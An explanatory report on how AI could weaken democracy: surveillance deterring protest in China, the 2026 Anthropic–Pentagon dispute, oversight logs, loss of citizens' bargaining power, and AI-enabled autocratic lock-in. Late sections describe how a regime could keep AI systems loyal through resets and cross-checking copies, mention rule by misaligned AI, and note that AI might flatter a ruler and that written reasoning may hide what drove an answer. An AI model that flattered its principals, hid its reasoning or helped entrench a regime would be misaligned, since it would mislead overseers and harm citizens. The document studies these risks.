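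One additional standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. That applies only to the protests that favourable weather adds, not to all protests, so if favourable weather would normally add four incidents, it would add about three. The reduction was larger where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. The researchers summarise it as half, but the coefficients they report imply closer to 60%. Cameras alone had no such effect, which suggests that the reduction came from the software's ability to identify people.

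Two checks support this reading. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security did not significantly reduce the effect of the weather, and neither did a recent history of unrest. But only the weather was random, so police forces that buy a lot of AI may also be better at repression in ways the study could not measure. The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, and in its simplest version it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

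The study is also relevant to whether officials can refuse orders. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This small shift is far from replacing a police force, but it leaves fewer officers who have to face a crowd and decide what to do.

### What carries over to democracies

Surveillance technology spreads easily between countries. Chinese firms that won police contracts after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. A camera system that identifies protesters works the same way in a democracy, and people there may also stay home from protests if they expect the police to recognise them.

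Beraja and colleagues' study of China supports the claim that AI surveillance deters people from protesting, but it leaves open whether an elected leader could use it to avoid losing office. They measured unrest, and an elected leader mainly has to worry about votes. Suppressing protest would help an incumbent only if it also weakened the opposition's campaign or made it easier to get away with seizing powers later. In a working democracy, journalists may expose the surveillance, its targets can sue, and voters can punish the government for it. Whether surveillance would keep a leader in office probably depends on how independent the courts and the press still are when the technology arrives.

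### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute in the United States tested whether an AI company could keep its products out of domestic surveillance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first leading AI company to put its systems on the government's classified networks, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

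According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential.

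Anthropic refused. In a social media post on 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

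Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. She also found that the designation did not fit the first law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But the company presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Lin also cited an email in which a senior Pentagon official told Amodei, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

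The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. The second law is broader and covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do. Otherwise, she reasoned, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful terms it disliked.

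The rulings are partly compatible, since the laws have different definitions and the Washington majority accepted that Anthropic had not acted with hostile intent. They conflict on why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the Washington majority found that it acted because contract negotiations had failed and that Anthropic's public advocacy had nothing to do with it. Lin also stressed that the two restrictions existed only in a contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, while the majority was more concerned with limits the company might train into the model.

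Judges also worried about AI's unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI a "fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. This unpredictability is a reason for caution about every AI supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

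The case also gives some evidence of how courts treat emergencies. The United States was at war with Iran when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. The government's lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon took such a severe measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In September the majority accepted that Anthropic could be heard after its exclusion instead of before. These judges may have been right about the military's needs, but a leader who invented or exaggerated an emergency could ask for the same deference.

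Federal agencies also put up little resistance, and began to drop Claude within hours of a social media post that Lin later held to be unlawful. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, but they probably refuse orders about software contracts much less often than orders to send troops into a parliament.

The litigation continues. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would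 probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

### Should a company limit what a government may lawfully do?

The government mainly argues that voters chose the president and Congress writes the laws that bind the military, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused them of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He says a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful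 uses. A Pentagon official told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to phone them for permission whenever it needed an exception. If true, that would be a serious problem in combat.

People who fear AI-enabled coups have their own reason to take this seriously. If company executives could decide what an army's AI will do, they would have some of the power they would need to lead a coup.

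Anthropic answered that it was not claiming authority over military decisions. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be very grave. It also argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that Congress did not foresee when it wrote the existing laws, so more surveillance is lawful than before. The company's lawyer told the appeals court that a government that distrusted Claude could stop buying it. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

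The government's argument is persuasive for ordinary military decisions but weaker for surveillance of citizens, which could make it harder for voters to hold the government to account. A company's terms of use are still a poor substitute for a law. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. The best argument for such limits is that they are a temporary measure until a legislature sets the rules. The September ruling makes it riskier for suppliers to impose them, and National Law Review warns that the government could now treat even ordinary software updates as a supply chain risk.

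### Rules for AI inside government

Law-following AI, which is trained to obey the law as well as its instructions, has been proposed as a safeguard against coups, but civilian agencies could also use it. It would refuse to fabricate evidence or to search records without a required warrant. Forethought supports the idea but notes that its proponents still have to decide which laws the AI should follow.

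The proposal has a weakness here because much of the slower route may be legal. Buying data is often lawful, and so is prosecuting someone for a real tax offence. A system that reads one file at a time might be unable to tell that all 20,000 files concern the opposition. Forethought also suggests a narrower rule against helping to undermine the constitutional order, but this would be hard to apply when every request looked routine.

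Logs of AI use could reveal abuse that isn't visible in any single request. Forethought wants agencies to log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, with software to flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. In the invented example above, a log of 20,000 searches that included nobody from the ruling party would be strong evidence of abuse. AI might be easier to audit than human officials, who rarely write down everything they consider. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer, and the agency under suspicion would keep the records.

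Someone outside the executive therefore has to read the logs. Forethought proposes giving the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, more capacity to examine AI in national security, and better protecting officials who report abuses to Congress. Legislators could attach these rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which have to pass. This oversight works best when the opposition controls at least one chamber, because members of a leader's own party have less reason to look for abuses.

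Governments could also refuse to buy AI that lacks such safeguards. But in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which prevents suppliers from adding their own limits.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's terms of use | Banned uses, if the supplier hears of them | The executive, by changing supplier |
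| Executive orders and department directives | Whatever they prohibit | The executive alone |
| Law-following AI required by statute | Requests that are clearly illegal | The legislature, though agencies might not comply |
| Logs that outside auditors can read | Patterns such as selective enforcement | The legislature, though agencies might obstruct access |

Some existing rules are in the second row. A Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. An executive order requires government AI to be truthful and politically neutral. Forethought would like Congress to refine that requirement and put it into law.

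A determined leader could get past all four. A president whose party controls the legislature can have statutes repealed, and one whose allies have replaced the judges, as Bukele's did in El Salvador, can ignore the statutes. But a repeal takes a public vote, which warns the opposition while there is still time to respond. Leaders also have some reason to accept limits, because the next government will inherit whatever AI systems they build, though this matters much less to a leader who plans to stay in power indefinitely.

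Forethought acknowledges that rules could also slow the adoption of AI and leave a democracy weaker against foreign rivals, so it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. It also wants to strengthen people outside government, through groups that track how agencies use AI and through secure communication tools that make organisers harder to target. These measures would do little to stop a sudden military takeover, but they could help a great deal against a leader who needs years to weaken the opposition. However, the communication tools would also help people plotting a takeover to hide it.

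## Citizens' loss of bargaining power as AI replaces their work

Democracy could also weaken without anyone intending it, if governments and companies stopped needing most people. Governments rely on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service, and companies need people as workers and customers. People can bargain because they can withhold these things, and on this view, citizens won schools, political rights and better pay partly by doing so.

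The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that depending on their people made states more responsive to them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses an ancient example to show how technology can change that dependence. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power spread. AI might concentrate power again if a state could use machines to defend and fund itself.

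### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over human roles. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen even if every AI system did what its users asked and none tried to seize power. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. People do this deliberately when they vote or boycott a company. It also happens automatically, because an economy or an army made up of people stops functioning if it treats them too badly. This second protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

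In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore mostly employ people to make things that people want. But a company that handed its decisions to faster and cheaper AI would gain an advantage, and its rivals would have to do the same or shrink. As wages became a smaller part of the economy, people would have less say in what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment, in which people might be richer than today but control only a tiny share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford basic necessities.

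Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote and discussed most material, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people. Voters get many of their political demands from the culture around them, so they might freely vote for things that were bad for them.

Taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on wages, automated security forces would not refuse orders, and AI might write laws too complicated for people to challenge. Elections could continue, and politicians would still officially make the decisions, but they would ask AI which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. An index such as V-Dem's might miss much of this because parties, voting and the press could all look healthy.

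Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society could make up for the power citizens lose in another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would prevent poverty, but citizens would rely on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that disempowerment could become worldwide and permanent, and might even end in human extinction. This would require many changes to go the same way in every country without anyone reversing them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence gradually declines. People could interrupt either process, and the longer the decline takes, the more elections they have to do so. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition between companies and between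 countries would put whoever slowed down first at a disadvantage.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine start from the same premise but focus on money and the people who control it. They expect AI to replace a large company's staff from the bottom up. The company first hires fewer junior employees, then lays people off during a downturn, and eventually needs at most its top executives. Once most income comes from AI, powerful people have less reason to pay for schools or welfare, because an educated and healthy population no longer brings them a return.

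Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that is supposed to afflict countries rich in oil or minerals. A government funded by oil doesn't have to ask taxpayers for money, so they can't demand a say in return. Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue to see whether AI is having this effect. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil, because it won't run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well.

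The two accounts disagree about who would end up with power. Drago and Laine mainly fear that a rich elite would neglect everyone else, and they think society can prevent this by building technology that keeps ordinary people useful. Kulveit and colleagues think even the elite might lose control to AI systems that work too fast for anyone to supervise, and they say nobody has a plausible plan to stop this. Kulveit and colleagues want international coordination, whereas Drago and Laine worry that a central authority over AI would itself become a danger. Both forecasts could be wrong even if their shared premise is right, because a loss of bargaining power could weaken democracy without ending it.

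### What a strike would cost the state

An example with invented numbers shows how bargaining power could shrink. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from labour, and a general strike halves the labour revenue. The state loses 40 units and will probably have to negotiate. If labour supplies only 20 units and AI companies supply the rest, the same strike costs the state 10 units, and it can wait for the strikers to run out of money.

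This can happen without workers becoming poorer. In the last row of the table, they pay the same amount of tax as before, but AI has made the budget four times as large.

| Economy | Revenue from labour | Other revenue | Cost of the strike | Share of budget lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly human work | 80 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| AI replaces most workers | 20 | 80 | 10 | 10% |
| AI adds to human work | 80 | 320 | 40 | 10% |

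The example covers only the power to stop paying, but citizens have other kinds of power. Votes count equally whatever people earn. Retired people pay little tax on wages and can't strike, yet most elected governments are very reluctant to cut their pensions. Courts can protect people who contribute nothing to the budget. Someone who owns shares in AI companies, perhaps through a pension fund, would have an income without a job. Protesters can block roads and embarrass a government whether or not they have jobs.

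How much power votes keep as AI replaces human work depends on why governments obey election results and court rulings. If leaders obey because soldiers and officials would otherwise abandon them, votes will lose much of their force once AI replaces those soldiers and officials. Votes could remain powerful for a long time if leaders obey because they believe in the rules or fear punishment by rival politicians.

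Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues write in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that people who lost one kind of power could previously fall back on another. When a rich elite captured a government, for example, the threat of unrest could restore some balance. They worry that AI will weaken citizens' economic, ideological, political and military leverage all at once. However, they describe autonomous military systems as still largely in development, so the four kinds of leverage aren't weakening at the same speed.

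### What happened in countries with oil

Oil states offer a partial test because their governments' income depends little on citizens' work. Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. This method avoids blaming oil for differences that existed before anyone found it. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarianism, and many of their tests suggested a benefit to democracy.

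*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the effect is recent. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts with the few large international companies that had taken most of the profits. If they are right, oil held back democracy only once the money reached the state. AI revenue now goes mainly to private companies, so the closer parallel would be a government that taxed those companies very heavily or took them over.

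The more important question for AI is whether existing democracies survive. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014), which used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to democratise but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies lasted. The data include only 72 changes from democracy to autocracy, so the study could have missed a small effect. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil shock. It similarly found that oil usually harmed democracy in the long run, but not where democracy was already strong.

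Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Its national oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Timor-Leste is far poorer and one of the most oil-dependent countries in the world, yet it has also consolidated a democracy. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that ethnic polarisation, winner-take-all elections and the parties' weak commitment to democracy explain Guyana's political troubles better than oil does. Guyana discovered vast oil deposits in 2015, and in 2020 its president refused for five months to accept an election defeat, but an earlier president had already suspended parliament in 2014 to avoid a no-confidence vote.

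These results are encouraging for established democracies, but the analogy between oil and AI has a serious limitation. Oil gave Norway's government another source of money, but Norwegians still pay taxes on their wages and staff the army and the civil service. Advanced AI might also replace these workers. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large income from something other than labour, but no country has yet tested whether democracy can survive when the state hardly needs its citizens' labour.

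Some rulers provide for their people even when they don't need their taxes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 a year. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that the threat of revolt pushed Oman's rulers to be generous. Drago and Laine reply that rulers with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt. Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition reduces protest in China, which gives this reply some support.

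### Companies with political power

If the income from AI stayed with private companies, they could gain political power without staging a coup or having exclusive access to the best models. A company whose AI runs hospitals, banks and tax offices can warn that a new law will force it to raise prices or leave the country. It can also spend some of its profits on lobbying and election campaigns to win laws that protect those profits. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect governments that rely on a few AI suppliers to become more dependent on them and less dependent on citizens. In *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), 55% of first-round expert panellists said they were especially worried about concentration of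 power.

The leading AI companies are growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion. At that rate, the two companies would take in about $108 billion a year. The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, so even confiscating all of their revenue would bring in only about 2% of that amount. The comparison leaves out chipmakers, cloud companies and businesses that profit from using AI, but it suggests that the American government is still very far from funding itself from AI.

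Evidence of monopoly power is mixed. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and few new rivals could match that. But both companies made operating losses in the quarter, which one would not expect of a monopoly. They may be accepting losses in the hope of dominating the market later.

The AI industry is also spending money on American elections. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political network that favours light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was donating $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger rules. This division limits the industry's influence, but voters who disagree with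 both groups have no comparable source of money.

Falling AI prices make it harder for any company to become indispensable. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. Open-weight models also let customers leave a supplier that abuses its position. But cheap AI makes it easier to replace workers, so it can reduce the power of both AI companies and employees.

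Open-weight models also need chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American export controls could weaken open-weight models as a check on American companies.

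Voters have some leverage too, because AI companies need land and electricity. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These voters got their way without striking or withholding taxes. But they were mostly worried about utility bills, water and pollution, and a company that loses one local vote may be able to build elsewhere. The economy also still needs workers, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen after AI had replaced most of them.

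### Ownership, competition and useful work

Broad ownership would give people an income from AI that didn't depend on having a job. A government could tax AI companies or buy shares in them and invest the money for everyone, as Norway does with its oil revenue. A government that paid people a monthly benefit could threaten to stop it, but would find it harder to take shares out of individual accounts that the courts protect. Ownership might still not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners, who started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes AI heavily to support its citizens could fall behind countries that don't.

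Competition policy would instead limit the companies' power. Regulators could block mergers between leading AI developers and make it easier for customers to switch. Governments could buy from several suppliers, since a company has less influence over a government that can easily replace it. But competition also pushes companies to automate, so breaking up the largest ones would do little for workers' bargaining power and might speed up its loss.

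Drago and Laine would rather delay that loss by building AI that makes people more productive. They want tools that people direct, models that small businesses can adapt using their own knowledge, and affordable computers to run them on. They don't expect this to work forever, but they think it would give people time to acquire assets and governments time to adapt. The plan's weakness is that companies will still fully automate a job once that becomes cheaper and better.

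Rules could slow companies' replacement of workers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting how much property AI systems can own. They also propose AI "delegates" that would represent a person's interests in negotiations too fast for people to follow. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them.

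The oil studies are a reason to act early, since the democracies that coped best with oil wealth had strong institutions before it arrived. Workers are also better placed to demand a share of AI companies, or limits on those companies' political spending, while they still supply most of a government's revenue than after they lose their jobs.

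## Whether an AI-backed autocracy could become permanent

Citizens without bargaining power would find it hard to remove a dictator, but dictatorships have also ended for reasons that had little to do with the public. If AI could prevent those endings too, a takeover would be much worse. The MIT severity scale rates an authoritarian takeover as severe and authoritarian lock-in as catastrophic. A dictatorship that rules 50 million people for 20 years deprives them of a billion person-years of political freedom, after which they can start to rebuild. If it lasted 1,000 years, the loss would be 50 billion person-years, and dozens of generations would live their whole lives under it.

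### Why past dictatorships ended

In extracts from his book chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", posted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes, which tried to control almost every part of life, did not last long. Hitler's fell in a war after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. If it was luck, future dictators could learn from these failures.

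Caplan thinks the main problem for a regime that wants to last is succession, because a founder's heirs may not share his convictions. A regime could try to shield future leaders from foreign ideas, but a closed country falls behind its rivals. He therefore sees danger in technology that solves the succession problem and in movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals. On Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He admits this involves guesswork.

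Solving the problem of succession might do little to prolong a typical dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, apparently because most dictators lose power in other ways. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011), which covers 258 autocrats since the Second World War, adds that a regime can often survive its ruler. Elites with no experience of choosing a leader through a party accepted the ruler's son as heir. Where the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually came from it too. Solving succession could matter more for the extreme regimes that worry Caplan, where a new leader may keep power but relax the repression.

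### How AI might block each way out

The table lists common ways for autocracies to end and how AI might prevent them.

| How autocracies end | How AI might prevent it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies and his heir changes course | AI systems keep applying the ruler's aims, or medicine extends his life | The aims may be unclear in new situations |
| Generals or officials turn on the ruler | Loyal machines do their jobs | The people who maintain the machines gain power |
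| The public revolts | AI identifies organisers, and robots obey orders to stop them | Organisers may find ways to hide |
| A foreign state defeats or outcompetes the regime | AI gives the regime a lead over every rival | Rivals have advanced AI too |
| The economy fails | AI keeps production going without public cooperation | The ruler can still make ruinous decisions |

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish two kinds of internal rebellion. In the first, the regime's own supporters launch the revolt or let it happen. Replacing those supporters with loyal AI would remove this risk. In the second, rebels win even though the regime's supporters stay united. This would become very unlikely if the regime were strong enough.

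Constant surveillance of a whole population would once have been too expensive. Finnveden and his co-authors estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, using one AI system to watch each person around the clock would cost about $88,000 per person a year, or $4.4 trillion for a country of 50 million. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the annual cost to $44 billion, and a regime probably wouldn't need to watch everyone this closely.

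### How a regime could preserve its goals

*AGI and Lock-in* goes much further than Caplan, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

Rulers have always been able to leave written instructions, but later generations have to interpret them. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented last year. An AI system that had learned a ruler's views in detail could answer such questions long after his death.

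Computers can also preserve information almost perfectly by storing several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy of an instruction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Keeping copies on several continents would protect them from fires and earthquakes. This part of the argument is strong, although extra copies don't help if they all have the same flaw.

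Keeping AI systems loyal is harder than keeping data intact, because a system has to learn about a changing world and what it learns might change its goals. The report suggests frequently resetting systems to a version the regime has already tested. For an important decision, the regime could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each the facts in a different order, and compare the answers. Copies that had learned less could also supervise those that had learned more. A very cautious regime could ban new technology and philosophy so that its systems rarely met anything unfamiliar.

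Finnveden and his co-authors are confident that goals could be stored and that a regime already dominating the world could defend itself. They are less certain that AI systems could be aligned with those goals and kept from drifting. They claim that lock-in is feasible but not that it is likely. The same methods could also protect a democracy or a list of human rights.

Their argument needs several assumptions besides AGI. The AI must reliably pursue the goals its makers intended, which developers cannot yet guarantee. The regime must want to keep its power, and it must have no serious military or economic rival. In their scenario, most of the world's powers agree to set up such an institution. A dictator who controlled one mid-sized country would be in a much weaker position.

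According to the report, if alignment failed, rule by misaligned AI would be more likely than a return to ordinary politics, so democracy would not necessarily benefit.

### Why a long-lived regime is not necessarily permanent

If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% a year, it has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). At 0.5%, it has about a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). These rates are illustrations, not estimates for real autocracies.

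| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |
| 5% at first, halving every 10 years | 37% | 36% | 36% |

A regime with a 0.5% risk of falling each year would probably outlive most of the adults it ruled, so it might well seem permanent to them. But it would have an even chance of falling within about 140 years and would almost certainly be gone within 1,000. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.01%.

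The last row shows why assuming a constant rate can be misleading. This regime starts out fragile and is less likely to last 50 years than the one with a steady 0.5% risk. But each decade adds only about half as much risk as the one before, so the total levels off, and the regime has about a 36% chance of never collapsing. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that lock-in could develop gradually, in roughly this way. A government that lacked some of the technology at the start could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to become secure for centuries.

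Small risks also add up for the rest of the world. If the chance of an irreversible lock-in were 0.1% each year, the chance of one within 1,000 years would be about 63%.

### How often autocratization has reversed

V-Dem's researchers use the term "U-turn" for a country becoming more autocratic and then more democratic again. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts only cases where both changes are substantial and are linked, for example because voters or protesters reacted against the decline. The recovery must also begin within five years of the decline ending. The paper identifies 98 U-turns in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022, or 48% of all episodes of autocratization. In the last 30 years of that period, 70% of episodes reversed.

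These figures include autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed. A January 2025 brief from the V-Dem Institute covers only declines that began in democracies. About 80% of them ended in democratic breakdown, but 46% of all the declines reversed after a breakdown. In the last 30 years, democracy returned after 54% of breakdowns. Successful reversals came on average within about five years of the start of the decline.

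Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, think this picture is too optimistic. In 36 of the 68 cases in which a country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy, it was not a democracy at the start or the end. They also found that before 1994, more than 80% of countries that regained democracy kept it at that level for at least five years. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Officials loyal to the old ruler often stay in their posts, and new leaders are reluctant to give up the powers they inherit. Nord and colleagues also regard Zambia as a warning, because it is already becoming less democratic again after its U-turn.

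This is bad for democracy but is not evidence of lock-in, because a country that keeps moving between democracy and autocracy has not settled permanently into either.

More worryingly, the brief reports that no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, has returned to its earlier level after more than a decade of autocratization. The V-Dem Institute calls reversal after that point "close to impossible". But long-lived autocracies do end. The Gambia began its return to democracy 22 years after its coup, and in 2020 Montenegro's voters removed a party that had ruled for nearly three decades. V-Dem does not count these recoveries as U-turns because they followed periods of relative stability. U-turn rates therefore show how often autocratization fails early on, and they cannot be used to estimate how often established dictatorships collapse in a given year.

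### Mistakes, failures and rivals

Dictators often get bad information because their subordinates are afraid to contradict them. The V-Dem Institute notes that a few autocrats have let democracy return by mistake, for example by calling a referendum after overestimating their own popularity. AI could help a ruler avoid such mistakes by measuring public opinion and reporting it without relying on frightened subordinates. But a ruler who punished unwelcome answers might end up with AI that flattered him, and accurate advice wouldn't help a ruler who ignored it.

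Automation would also create new weaknesses, since a single flaw could expose a whole army of identical machines to attack. Finnveden and his co-authors see cybersecurity as the main uncertainty in defending a dominant regime, because centralised power could make one attack far more damaging. The hacking results of December 2026 make this worry more concrete. But a regime might use the same AI to find and repair its weaknesses, so it is hard to say whether attackers or the regime would benefit more.

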